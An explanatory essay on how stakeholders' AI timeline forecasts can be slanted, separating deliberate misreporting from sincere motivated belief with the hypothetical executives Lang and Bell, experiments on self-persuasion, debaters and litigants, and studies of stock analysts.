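# Sincere motivated belief and deliberate misreporting in AI forecasts

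## What separates a lie from a convenient belief?

Much of what the public hears about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) comes from people with a stake in it, such as company founders, investors, researchers and campaigners. This can slant their forecasts in two ways. A forecaster may deliberately misreport, stating something he does not believe in order to influence his audience. Or he may hold a motivated belief, which is sincere but shaped by his wishes and interests as well as by the evidence. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have studied the difference, though much of their evidence comes from other fields, such as construction.

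Two hypothetical chief executives, Lang and Bell, each run an AI company and need to raise money. Both tell investors that human-level AI will arrive within three years. Lang privately expects it in ten years, but says three to raise the money. Bell believes her forecast, but she formed it by reading the papers that announced breakthroughs, skipping the ones that reported failures, and asking only her most excited engineers.

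### The terms

*Forecasting, planning and goals*, a chapter of an online textbook from OTexts, defines forecasting as predicting the future as accurately as possible from all the information available. A forecaster's belief is the answer she would give herself in private, and her report is the answer she gives an audience. An incentive is anything she stands to gain or lose by the answer, such as a share price, new recruits, a regulator's attention, or just the comfort of thinking that her work matters.

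A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Strictly, the forecaster's belief is a probability distribution over dates, and "three years" is its median, meaning the forecaster thinks AI is as likely as not to reach that level within three years.

The stated level is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Definitions vary between companies and may vary within one. The charter of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* uses the phrase "generally smarter than humans". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, speaks of a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticizes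 that wording for leaving out physical tasks such as walking. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores models from 0% to 100% using tests adapted from human psychology. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the models scored in 2025 fell short of that standard because, despite their wide knowledge, they had severe weaknesses, notably in storing long-term memories.

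So two honest people who agree on all the evidence can still give dates years apart if they define AGI differently. A forecaster can also change the wording between making a prediction and defending it. *AGI Hype*, an online essay, accuses the industry of something close to this, arguing that the looser definitions now in use would let a company call a reliable office agent AGI. Lang and Bell both use the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

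### The arithmetic of a slanted forecast

Four quantities add up to any forecast that a person states:

**report = what the evidence supports + belief bias + reporting bias + honest error**

A forecaster's belief can differ from what the available evidence supports. Belief bias is the part of that gap that consistently leans one way. Honest error is the rest, such as a misread chart, which could as easily have moved the forecast in the other direction. Reporting bias is the gap between what the forecaster says and what he believes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the evidence supports eight years. A minus sign means "sooner".

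| | Evidence supports | Belief bias | Reporting bias | Honest error | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang | 8 | 0 | −7 | +2 | 3 |
| Bell | 8 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Lang privately expects ten years, which is two more than the evidence supports. He has no motive to prefer a later date, so those two years count as honest error; perhaps he gave too much weight to one project that stalled. He then takes off seven years when he speaks to investors. Bell takes off five years while forming her belief, before she tells anyone her forecast. An outsider who somehow knew that the evidence supported eight years would find the same five-year gap in both forecasts, and couldn't tell from the number three how much of the gap came from belief and how much from misreporting. In practice the outsider does not know the eight either, since people dispute what the evidence supports.

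Honest error is the easiest of the four to rule out, at least in theory. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies why large construction projects overrun, argues in *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) that if simple mistakes caused bad forecasts, the errors would scatter more evenly around zero. The errors in his sample did not, so he rejected that explanation. The test is weaker for AI, where forecasters all read the same few charts and can all go wrong together. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress by the widest margin. They had no obvious reason to want slow progress. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it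 reached 94% by September. He says that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often chose a forecast between the two possibilities. The fact that many AI forecasts err in the same direction is therefore weak evidence that anyone's interests caused the error.

On the usual philosophical definition, only Lang lies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives it as making a statement one believes false to another person, with the intention that the other person believe it true. Bell believes her statement, so it fails the test however badly she came by it. (Some people would stretch the word to cover her.)

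Research on construction makes a similar but slightly different distinction. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) sorts the causes of failed forecasts into delusion, deception and bad luck. Delusion comes from habits of thought, such as planning a project from its own details and ignoring how similar projects turned out, while deception comes from incentives. Flyvbjerg's *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) loosely calls optimism bias "self-deception". Self-deception strictly means acquiring or keeping a false belief, against evidence one has, because one wants it to be true, so a planner who is merely cheerful by temperament isn't self-deceived. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2013), which Flyvbjerg wrote with colleagues, classes "optimism" calculated in response to incentives as deliberate deception.

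Bell fits neither category. Her interests shaped her belief by steering what she read and whom she asked, but she calculated nothing. In *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022), Flyvbjerg infers that any bias in big projects under heavy political pressure is likely to come mainly from strategic misrepresentation, with honest optimism playing a lesser role. AI companies raise enormous sums under intense attention, so the same reasoning would imply that most of their executives are like Lang. But if incentives can also shape what people believe, strong incentives are just as much a reason to expect executives like Bell.

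### Cases that the two-way split leaves out

Some forecasts are slanted even though nobody lied and nobody's interests influenced their beliefs. Suppose seven engineers with no preference about when AGI arrives expect it in 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11 years, an average of eight. The three with the shortest timelines start AI companies, and the other four don't because they see no business in it yet. The founders' average is six, two years shorter than the whole group's, though every forecast is honest. This effect is called selection, and it happens here because people who were already optimistic end up in jobs that reward optimism. Changing a founder's pay would not change her forecast, because her pay didn't influence it. Selection can also work in the other direction, since people already alarmed by AI are the most likely to join organisations that warn about it.

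An executive may also have no belief to misreport. An interviewer asks him for a date he has never worked out, and he says three years because a rival said four. The best-known analysis of this condition is *On Bullshit*, by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Frankfurt argues that a liar must think he knows the truth, because he is leading people away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't care what is true and says whatever suits his purpose. The New Republic's review of the essay, also titled *On Bullshit*, replies that the bullshitter is still a liar of a sort, because he has to hide his indifference. Frankfurt largely agrees, saying that the bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to.

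The practical difference is large for forecasts. Lang's false number is based on his real estimate of ten, so a listener who knew his habits could work back towards it. The indifferent executive's three has no estimate behind it, so the terms for belief bias and reporting bias cannot be given values. Frankfurt thinks bullshit is unavoidable when people have to talk about more than they know, and a chief executive is in that position when every interviewer asks for the date of AGI.

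Confusing targets with forecasts is more innocent. The textbook chapter from OTexts distinguishes forecasts from goals, which are what one would like to happen, and says businesses often mix them up. Journalists do too. In July 2026 The Information reported that ChatGPT was close to a billion weekly users, seven months late. It called the missed date a target in the headline, then wrote both that OpenAI had been "hoping" to meet it and that it had "originally expected" to. Similarly, a chief executive may set "AGI in three years" as a deadline for her staff while she herself expects it to take six. Nobody in the office is misled, but once investors hear the deadline as a prediction, it has the same effect as a reporting bias of minus three years. Unlike a weather forecast, a target can also help bring about the outcome it describes.

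A careful speaker can mislead without saying anything false. Suppose Lang's middle estimate is ten years, but he also gives a 15% chance to three years or less. He can then say "We could have human-level AI within three years" and believe it, but many listeners will remember only the "three years". *Artful Paltering*, by Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, calls this paltering, the active use of truthful statements to convey a mistaken impression. Time magazine reports that their experiments involved more than 1,750 people, and that over half of a group of business executives admitted to paltering. Palterers may feel they have done nothing wrong, but Alex Fradera, writing for the British Psychological Society, describes a negotiation experiment in which participants who learned the truth judged paltering as harshly as lying.

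People also make true but narrower statements after a forecast's deadline has passed. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within about six months. According to *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a critic's essay, Amodei later said that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it works with, and then, when questioned, that it was true for many teams but not everywhere. The critic calls this obfuscation, but Amodei would also have said this if he had meant his own company all along, and his words alone don't show which explanation is right.

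Mixtures of motivated belief and deliberate misreporting are probably common. Suppose the evidence supports a forecast of eight years, but an executive believes five and says three. His belief bias is minus three years and his reporting bias is minus two. The two biases can also cancel. If he tells a legislature eight years because he fears that five would bring regulation, his report matches the evidence exactly, even though both his belief and his reporting are biased.

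Flyvbjerg and colleagues say that the largest errors come when delusion and deception work together, and one of their cases has enough figures to roughly separate the two. The government of New South Wales published a budget of 7 million Australian dollars for the Sydney Opera House, which finally cost 102 million. Kim Utzon, the architect's son, says that the published figure was an eighth of the real budget, which would have been about 56 million. By his account, politicians hid about 49 million of the cost, and the planners underestimated it by another 46 million. Utzon has a family reason to blame the politicians, so the exact split deserves some caution.

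### A biased forecast can be right

Bias is a fault in how someone arrived at a forecast or passed it on, whether or not the forecast comes true. If AGI arrives in three years, Bell will have been right for poor reasons and Lang by accident. If it arrives in two, both will have been too cautious, although both leaned towards an early date. Lang will have lied in either case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the point with Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by inventing a hiding place for his comrade, who turns out to be there. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy and still be faulty because of how it was made.

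Pointing to someone's incentives does not refute their forecast. The leaders of AI companies had the most to gain from short timelines, but in Todd's scoring they were only slightly too optimistic. A listener who took their "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. Superforecasters did much worse. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach 90 billion dollars of combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that by July. This doesn't show that the leaders were unbiased. They may have known things that outsiders did not, or they may have leaned towards fast progress during 18 months when progress happened to be fast.

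Someone who hears "three years" from an interested party must therefore decide how much to adjust the forecast, or the weight they give it, for its likely bias. For Lang and Bell the right correction happens to be the same five years, which suggests that sincerity may matter less here than people assume. The listener must also decide whom to hold answerable if investors or governments act on the forecast and it fails. Lang chose his words and Bell chose her reading, while a founder who has her job because of selection may have done neither. *AGI Hype* claims that outsiders can analyse the industry's incentives but can never produce evidence of its intentions. If so, there may be no fair way to treat Lang and Bell differently.

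## How can an incentive change what a forecaster believes?

Nobody can believe something simply because it would pay. If an investor offered Bell a million dollars to believe that AGI will arrive next Tuesday, she could say she believed it, but she couldn't make herself believe it. An incentive can change a belief only indirectly, by affecting what evidence a person looks for, how hard she tests it and what she later remembers of it.

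### The puzzle of self-deception

Lang expects AGI in ten years, but he deceives investors who don't know this by telling them he expects it in three. Self-deception looks like the same act with one person as both deceiver and victim, which seems impossible. The deceiver must know the truth and the victim must not, so Bell would have to believe and disbelieve her own forecast at once. She would also have to carry out a plan to mislead herself without seeing through it.

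Some philosophers accept that self-deceivers intend to deceive themselves, and try to explain how they manage it. Donald Davidson proposed that a person can hold contradictory beliefs if the mind keeps them apart. Others describe self-deception as a process that takes time. In a stock example, a woman who dreads a meeting three months away writes the wrong date in her diary, counting on her bad memory to lose the real one. By the time of the meeting, she sincerely believes the wrong date. Similarly, an executive who knows that doubts would spoil his sales pitch could tell his assistant to stop forwarding pessimistic papers. A year later, he may have forgotten the instruction and noticed only that the research he sees is encouraging.

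Alfred Mele, in *Self-Deception Unmasked* (2001), argues that such schemes are unusual, and that ordinary self-deception requires neither an intention to deceive nor a pair of contradictory beliefs. On his account, someone is self-deceived if a desire leads her to treat the evidence in a biased way, this treatment causes her belief, the belief is false, and the evidence she has favours the opposite. He relaxes the last condition for people like Bell, who have mostly favourable evidence because they read selectively, even though better evidence was easily available. Bell wants AGI to be near, so she pays attention to papers announcing breakthroughs and gets bored by those reporting failures. She never aims at a false belief. If AGI does arrive in three years, her belief will be true and she won't count as self-deceived, though the belief will still be motivated.

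José Luis Bermúdez objected that if desire alone biases belief, it is unclear why people believe only some of the things they want to be true. Bell would love to think that her company has unlimited cash, yet she knows the bank balance to the dollar. A philosopher who thinks motivated belief is intentional can answer that people choose which beliefs to bias. Mele draws instead on a psychological theory that people test an idea harder when wrongly accepting it would hurt them more. A mistake about the bank balance would hurt Bell within a month. Wrongly expecting AGI in three years may do her little harm until the three years are up, whereas wrongly doubting it could drive away recruits and investors now. If Mele is right, long-range forecasts are unusually prone to motivated belief.

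Whichever account is correct, the belief is sincere by the time the forecaster states it. (The difference matters more for whether she is to blame.)

### How a wish gets into a belief

Bell's bias began with what she looked for. In *Strategically delusional*, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019) gave 600 Americans a 30-question general-knowledge test online. Half then estimated how well they had done, with a cash reward for the most accurate. The other half first wrote an essay to persuade strangers that they had done well, then made their own estimates. Before starting either task, some people in each half could choose ten of their answers to check. The essay-writers had got 80% of the answers they checked right, compared with 67% for the estimators.

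Online, most of the difference between the essay-writers and the estimators came from the estimators, who checked answers they doubted and so saw results about 12 percentage points worse than their true scores. The prospect of persuading someone mainly removed this tendency to look for mistakes. When the researchers repeated the exercise with 100 students in an Australian laboratory, the essay-writers did favor flattering answers, choosing ones with results about 12 points better than their true scores.

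The effect on belief is less clear than the effect on search. Relative to their real scores, the online essay-writers' estimates were 0.8 questions higher than the estimators'. In the laboratory the difference was 2.8 questions, but about 1.1 of those arose because the essay-writers happened to do worse on the test, which they took before hearing about any essay. Online, people who could choose what to check were not measurably more overconfident than people who couldn't.

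A person can also apply stricter standards to unwelcome evidence. Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed this in 1992 with a fake medical test, in which students wetted a strip of paper with saliva and the paper never changed colour. Students who thought this meant a health problem took longer to accept the result, and repeated the test more often, than students who thought it meant they were well. Similarly, Bell might accept a breakthrough after reading a paper's summary, but search the methods of a paper reporting failure until she finds a flaw. Her criticism may be fair, but her choice of which papers to check is biased, so she could still reach the wrong conclusion.

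In lopsided updating, a person takes in both kinds of news but gives the bad news too little weight. Suppose Bell starts out thinking that AGI is as likely to arrive within three years as later. Each piece of good news is twice as likely to appear if the early date is right, and each piece of bad news is twice as likely if the later date is right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, tells her to double the odds for good news and halve them for bad. Five pieces of each should leave her at 50%, where she began. If she gives bad news half its proper weight, she divides the odds by the square root of two (about 1.41) instead of by two:

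**odds after five pieces of each = (2 ÷ 1.41)⁵ ≈ 5.7 to 1, or 85%**

A forecaster who gives good news more weight than bad can become confident even when the evidence is perfectly balanced. Researchers disagree about whether people do this. *The ego is no fool* (Burro and Castagnetti, 2024) reviews the experiments on how people react to news about their own abilities. Early experiments found that good news changed people's beliefs more than bad news did, several later ones found no such difference, and recent work has looked for the conditions under which it appears.

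An incentive can also affect what people later remember of the evidence. In Thompson and Loewenstein's (1992) *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, people who bargained over wages remembered more of the facts that favoured their own side. Repeating a favourable argument may add to the bias. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* gives the example of an auditor who persuades a client to keep her firm by arguing that she can help the client succeed. Those arguments are then likely to influence her when she reports on whether the client can stay in business. A chief executive who has given the same optimistic pitch forty times is in a similar position when she considers what she believes.

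### Why a wish would have any influence

Ziva Kunda gave the classic psychological account in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She distinguished wanting to reach an accurate conclusion from wanting to reach a particular one. She argued that people who want a particular conclusion still try to be reasonable. They search their memories for facts and rules that support it, and accept it only if they can build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. How far their wishes can change their beliefs therefore depends on how ambiguous the evidence is. Evidence about AI progress is much more ambiguous than Bell's bank statement, which can be read only one way. Todd recalled, for example, that in early 2025 even careful forecasters could not tell whether a recent speed-up would last.

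Kunda's theory explains how people reach convenient beliefs, but not why they want to reach them. Robert Trivers, an evolutionary biologist, suggested why this tendency might have evolved, and later developed the idea with the psychologist William von Hippel. A liar has to keep track of both the truth and the lie, and the effort may show in hesitation or nerves. Someone who believes her own story avoids both problems. On this theory, Bell has an advantage over Lang in front of investors, and she leans towards believing in three years because she will have to convince them of it.

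The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole treat a belief as something that has value to its holder. It may feel good, as when a researcher believes that her work will change the world. It may also be useful, as when a founder who overrates her chances works harder and procrastinates less. But acting on a mistaken belief can do harm. People distort a belief more when it is worth more to them, but what Bénabou and Tirole call the constraints of reality limit how far they can go.

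If Bell never had to raise money again, Trivers's theory implies that her bias should shrink, because she would have nobody to persuade. Bénabou and Tirole's theory allows the bias to continue for as long as the belief comforts her or keeps her working.

### Paying people to persuade

Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested Trivers's theory in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), with 688 people in two experiments. In the main experiment, 288 people in Munich took a ten-minute intelligence test and competed in groups of four. Half of them then learned that they could earn 15 euros by convincing interviewers, face to face, that they had finished in the top two of their group. Before any interviews, everyone privately stated the probability that they had finished in the top two. Answering honestly gave them the best chance of winning a three-euro prize.

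Half of the people in groups of four finish in the top two, so accurate answers would average about 50%. People who weren't expecting to persuade anyone averaged 57.8%, and people expecting an interview averaged 62.0%. That difference is barely statistically significant by the usual test, and is not significant if one participant who answered 5% is excluded. The second experiment, with 400 people, gave stronger evidence, with averages of 54.4% and 60.8%. Across both experiments, the difference was about 0.3 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average.

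The researchers also tested whether interviewers gave more confident contestants higher ratings. Before the interviews, they gave each contestant a hint about the result. The hint was wrong a quarter of the time, so luck made some people more confident than others who had done equally well. Contestants could say only one sentence, giving their probability of having come in the top two. For each extra point of private confidence, interviewers rated a contestant's chances about 0.3 points higher (plausible range 0.07 to 0.57). Roughly half of this advantage came from something other than the number the contestant gave, which fits the idea that people can notice sincerity. Interviewers who had taken a short lesson in spotting liars did not seem to respond to confidence, but a fault in the random hints makes that part of the experiment hard to interpret.

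These contestants had only just heard about the money, and believed what they said about a test they had taken minutes before. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) instead studied people skilled at arguing about public questions. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, where organisers announce a topic, assign each team a side at random, and give everyone 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debate began, the researchers asked each debater how likely it was that certain statements were true. For a debate on whether to regret free movement within the European Union, they asked how likely it was that more than 35% of Britons in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the border-free Schengen Area. If true, this would support the side arguing for regret.

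A debater's chance of winning a prize depended on her answer:

**chance of winning = 1 − (truth − stated probability)²**

Here "truth" is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Suppose a debater thinks the probability is 60%. If she says 60%, her chance of winning is 76% on average. If she exaggerates and says 80%, it falls to 72%. Whatever probability she believes, reporting it always gives her the best chance of winning.

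Before the topics came out, both sides held the same beliefs on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, they were 7 percentage points apart on the facts, with each side leaning towards the answers that helped its case. They were also 6 points apart on how often the proposing side would win the same debate in other rooms, where their own skill could make no difference. Their donations to related charities barely differed at that stage. An hour of hearing the other side did not reliably close the gaps. At the two online tournaments, the researchers asked about the facts again the next day and found that about 80% of the gap left after the debates was still there.

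Schwardmann and colleagues also varied the prize at the online tournaments, from 5 euros to 50. The gap on the facts was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. This is limited evidence that the answers were sincere, because the margin of error is wide enough that the larger prize could have removed about five of the 7.5 points. The payment rule also penalizes small errors very little. If each side leans by 3.5 points, producing a 7-point gap, a well-informed debater loses an average of only about 6 cents on a 50-euro prize. The researchers put the actual loss at 2 euros by comparing debaters with the tournament's judges, but the judges may have known more. Small insincere exaggerations would have cost almost as little. The survey setting is better evidence of sincerity, because the debaters had nobody to win over there. Some might have guessed what the researchers hoped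 to find, but leaving out the 19% who came close did not shrink the effect.

Ordinary preparation caused part of the shift. Debaters thought of nearly one more argument for their own side than for the other, which accounts for an estimated 44% of the shift in their confidence but only 14% of the shift in their factual beliefs. They knew why they had more arguments for one side but still failed to allow for it. The most experienced debaters showed about half the usual bias in their factual beliefs but the usual amount in their confidence. The judges, many of them former debaters, predicted the bias quite well, so knowing about the bias evidently does not prevent it.

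### Litigants who read the same file

In 1995 Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer published an experiment that shows when the bias arises. Autor (2006) describes the design in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Pairs of people read the same 27 pages about a real motorcycle accident, in which the rider was suing a driver for $100,000. They guessed what a judge had awarded, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000, and then tried to settle the case between themselves. Some learned which side they were on before reading the file, and others only after reading it and making their guesses.

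People who knew which side they were on before reading the case file disagreed more about what the judge would award, and settled less often, than people who learned their side afterward. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, conclude that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. Reading a file in a slanted way is easier than slanting an estimate one has already made. A company that wants an honest timeline from its staff might therefore ask for one before telling them what answer it needs.

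*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) later used the same case to test a way to reduce the bias, with 98 business students. In pairs who only read the file, the rider's side expected an award 21,783 dollars higher, on average, than the driver's side did. In pairs who were also asked to write down the weaknesses in their own case first, the difference was 4,676 dollars. Only 4% of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the rest. In earlier experiments, warning people about the bias had no effect, and they expected their opponents to show it but thought themselves immune.

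These students were biased even though they stood to lose money, since failing to settle cost both sides legal fees. The size of the effect is less certain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory and again found that people settled less often when they knew their side first, but the effect was substantially smaller, on average about half the original size by Schwardmann and colleagues' calculation.

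### What random assignment proves

Researchers have also studied real lawyers, whose predictions about their own cases lean towards their clients. But as Spamann (2020) points out in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, lawyers partly choose which side to work for. A lawyer who thinks that tenants usually have the better case may choose to represent tenants, in which case her optimism led to her job rather than resulting from it. Comparisons between groups of AI forecasters have the same problem. A survey showing that company founders expect AGI sooner than professors do would fit the theory that founding a company changes beliefs, but it would fit equally well if people who already expected AGI soon were more likely to become founders.

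Assigning roles by lot removes that explanation, because a coin toss cannot depend on anyone's opinions. In terms of the four quantities that make up a forecast, the evidence supports the same answer for both groups, so that term cancels when one subtracts one group's average report from the other's. Honest errors roughly cancel too, given enough people. What remains is:

**gap between groups = difference in belief bias + difference in reporting bias**

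Among real founders, the errors do not cancel, because the people who honestly erred towards early dates are the ones who started companies. Random assignment avoids this selection effect. It also lets researchers detect bias without knowing the right answer, which is useful for questions about the future. If two similar groups give different probabilities for the same event, at least one group must be wrong, but the comparison does not show which one, or whether both are.

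Spamann studied 391 law students who argued a mock Supreme Court case about insider trading. Most learned their side in class, half an hour or less before speaking. Afterwards, 50% of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those who had argued against it. Reminding students that they were now neutral observers made no measurable difference. The same gap could have appeared if 70% of the students were unbiased and the other 30% always predicted that their own side would win, so it does not show that everyone was biased.

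Random assignment alone cannot separate the two terms on the right of the equation, which limits what the best-known experiment on professionals can show. In American courts each side hires its own experts, and lawyers look for experts they expect to agree with them, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains. To avoid this selection effect, Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files for risk, after leading some to think that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had (*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, 2013). Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, by as much as 0.85 standard deviations.

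That is a large effect in experienced people doing their normal work, but they were reporting their scores to a client. An expert who privately thought an offender fairly safe could have scored him as dangerous to please the prosecution. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013) treats most of the effect as unconscious but allows that some of the experts may have deliberately favoured the side that hired them. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the experts still did not recognise their own bias after the researchers sent them their scores for comparison. This is some evidence that they were sincere, although someone who had knowingly shaded a score would also have reason to deny being biased. The debaters and the Munich contestants are better evidence about belief, even though their effects are smaller.

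| Experiment | People | Reward for accuracy? | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldà and colleagues, online | 600 adults | Yes | 0.11 |
| Schwardmann and colleagues, debates | 473 debaters | Yes | 0.26 (facts), 0.23 (side's chances), 0.05 (charities) |
| *Deception and Self-Deception* | 688 adults | Yes | 0.31 |
| Litigants, 1995 original | 94 participants | Yes | 0.93 (judge's award) |
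| *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* | 108 experts | No | Up to 0.85 |

### How far the evidence reaches

The effects are smaller outside the laboratory. Schwardmann and colleagues found that the average effect among their debaters was only about a fifth as large as in seven earlier laboratory experiments. They suspect that laboratory researchers pick topics that leave much room for bias, and that journals favor striking results. If so, the true effect in laboratories is also smaller than the published average.

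Some experiments have not detected motivated belief. Burro and Castagnetti had 317 people in Peru guess their own rank, from one to ten, after receiving a message from another player who knew it. For some the rank came from an intelligence test, and for others it was a random number. In one version the other player had a reason to flatter, because he earned more if the guesser thought he ranked high. The messages changed people's guesses, but flattery about intelligence worked no better than the same news about a random number. The experiment could reliably detect only an average difference of about 0.7 ranks or more, so it may have missed a small effect. Hagenbach and Saucet used a similar game in which senders could be vague but could not lie. They did find that, in some versions, people were less sceptical of messages about their own intelligence.

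The Peruvian guessers were in the position of an investor hearing a pitch, not the founder giving it, so the result doesn't contradict the experiments on persuaders. But it suggests a limit on motivated belief. Everyone in the game knew that the other player gained from misleading them, and they allowed for it. Bell's excited engineers have no obvious motive to mislead her, so she has less reason to be on guard against them.

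*On Self-Serving Strategic Beliefs* more directly challenges the idea that having a use for a belief is always enough to produce it. Players in its game could take money from an opponent to prevent him from harming them later, which gave them a motive to think badly of him. When they were paid for accuracy, they judged his intentions no more harshly than neutral outsiders did.

Researchers also disagree about whether wishes contribute much to this bias. Spamann avoids the term "motivated reasoning" because Engel and Glöckner (2012) found, in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, that people stay biased after they have given up the role and have nothing left to gain. The rival explanation is that a person who works on one side of a case fits the evidence into a coherent story and still believes it afterwards, even if she doesn't care who wins. This doesn't easily explain the Munich experiments, where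 contestants became more confident before they had argued for anything. For debaters and law students, both explanations are open. An incentive could change beliefs in either way, since a company that pays someone to argue for a short timeline gives her a reason to believe in it and also has her rehearse the arguments every week.

None of these experiments measured how many years an incentive takes off an AI timeline, but their results can be roughly converted into years. In the earlier example, seven engineers expected AGI in five to 11 years, and their forecasts had a standard deviation of two years. With that spread, the debaters' gap on the facts would equal about six months, and the average laboratory effect about 21 months. Bell's belief is five years from what the evidence supports, so if incentives in real companies affect beliefs only as strongly as in these experiments, a bias as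 large as hers would need an additional cause, such as selection.

Incentives may affect a founder more strongly than they affected the debaters, because she lives with them for years, while the debaters had 15 minutes. The little evidence on duration doesn't show that the bias grows over time. One group of Spamann's students learned their side five days ahead and were about as biased as the rest, but that group was small and had different reading material. Researchers can't randomly assign people to run AI companies for a decade, which is one reason economists have also studied what finance professionals do with their own money.

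*Are Biases Contagious?* (Grunewald, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment in which talking reduced motivated beliefs, even among people who shared the same bias. The biased beliefs persisted, however, when participants had first seen a range of outside opinions. This exception may apply to people who work on AI, who have seen published timelines of almost every length.

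## Do analysts and financial advisers believe their own biased forecasts?

Finance professionals leave records of what they told the public, what they told other audiences and sometimes how they invested their own money. Economists have used these records to work out whether people who give biased forecasts believe them. Some stock analysts apparently don't, but Canadian financial advisers mostly do, and they lose money as a result.

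### Analysts with two audiences

A sell-side analyst works for a bank or broker and publishes research on companies whose shares its customers might trade. She gives each company a recommendation, from "strong sell" to "strong buy", and forecasts its earnings per share for the year. Recommendations lean towards "buy", especially when the analyst is "affiliated", meaning that her own bank has recently helped the company sell shares. In *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (2007, revised 2014), Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that 63% of affiliated analysts' recommendations were "buy" or "strong buy", compared with 54% of other analysts'.

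This gap alone doesn't show that affiliated analysts misreport, because an analyst's honest enthusiasm for a company may have encouraged her bank to take it on as a client. To test for misreporting, Malmendier and Shanthikumar compared each analyst's recommendation, which she has strong reasons to inflate, with her earnings forecast, which she has little reason to inflate.

Analysts' incentives differ between recommendations and earnings forecasts because different investors respond to each. Malmendier and Shanthikumar sorted trades on the New York Stock Exchange by size, treating trades of up to $20,000 as small investors' and trades above $50,000 as large investors'. When an unaffiliated analyst raised a recommendation, both groups bought to a similar extent. When an affiliated analyst did so, large investors reacted less strongly, presumably because they allowed for the analyst's conflict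 of interest, while small investors reacted just as strongly. With earnings forecasts, large investors bought when the forecast rose and sold when it fell. Small investors tended to buy whenever a new forecast appeared, even if it was lower than the last one.

An analyst who inflates a recommendation therefore gains purchases from small investors and loses little with large ones, who correct for the slant. If she inflates an earnings forecast, small investors won't notice, and large investors will hold the mistake against her when the company announces its results. The company's managers also give her a reason to treat recommendations and forecasts differently, because they like a "buy" but want an earnings forecast low enough to beat.

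A sincere optimist has no reason to separate them. If she expects the company to do unusually well, both her recommendation and her forecast should be higher than other analysts'. Malmendier and Shanthikumar turned this idea into a score:

**two-tongues score = recommendation optimism − forecast optimism**

Optimism here means distance above the consensus, which is the average of analysts' current views. Recommendations run from 1 (strong sell) to 5 (strong buy), and the gap between an analyst's earnings forecast and the consensus is a percentage of the share price. Suppose the consensus on a $40 share is a "buy", with earnings of $2.00. An analyst who says "strong buy" but forecasts earnings of $1.90 is one point above the consensus on the recommendation and ten cents below it on earnings, or 0.25% of the share price. Her score is the recommendation gap minus the earnings gap, 1 − (−0.25)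 = 1.25, and any score above zero counts as strategic.

Malmendier and Shanthikumar scored pairs of recommendations and forecasts that an analyst issued for the same stock on the same day. They found that 56% of the pairs scored above zero, and conclude that more than half of analysts distort strategically. An analyst who scored above zero on a stock had a 62% chance of doing so again at the next opportunity, compared with 49% for one who hadn't. These chances were almost the same for affiliated and unaffiliated analysts, which suggests that some people are more inclined to misreport than others, whatever their bank's interests.

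Both results are weaker than they sound. The median score was 0.02, and chance alone would put about half of all scores above zero. Zero is also a low cutoff. If the analyst in the example had forecast earnings of $2.10 instead, she would be above the consensus on both counts, as a sincere optimist would be, but her score of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 would still count as strategic. Persistence has an innocent explanation too, since an analyst who honestly thinks a company's shares are cheap despite a poor year could repeatedly score above zero.

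Malmendier and Shanthikumar repeated the calculation with older recommendations that were still in force. The chance that an analyst who had scored above zero would do so again then rose to 75%, against 34% for analysts who had not scored above zero before. They treat a failure to downgrade as a form of distortion, which is reasonable, but some of the increase is automatic because one unchanged recommendation can count several times.

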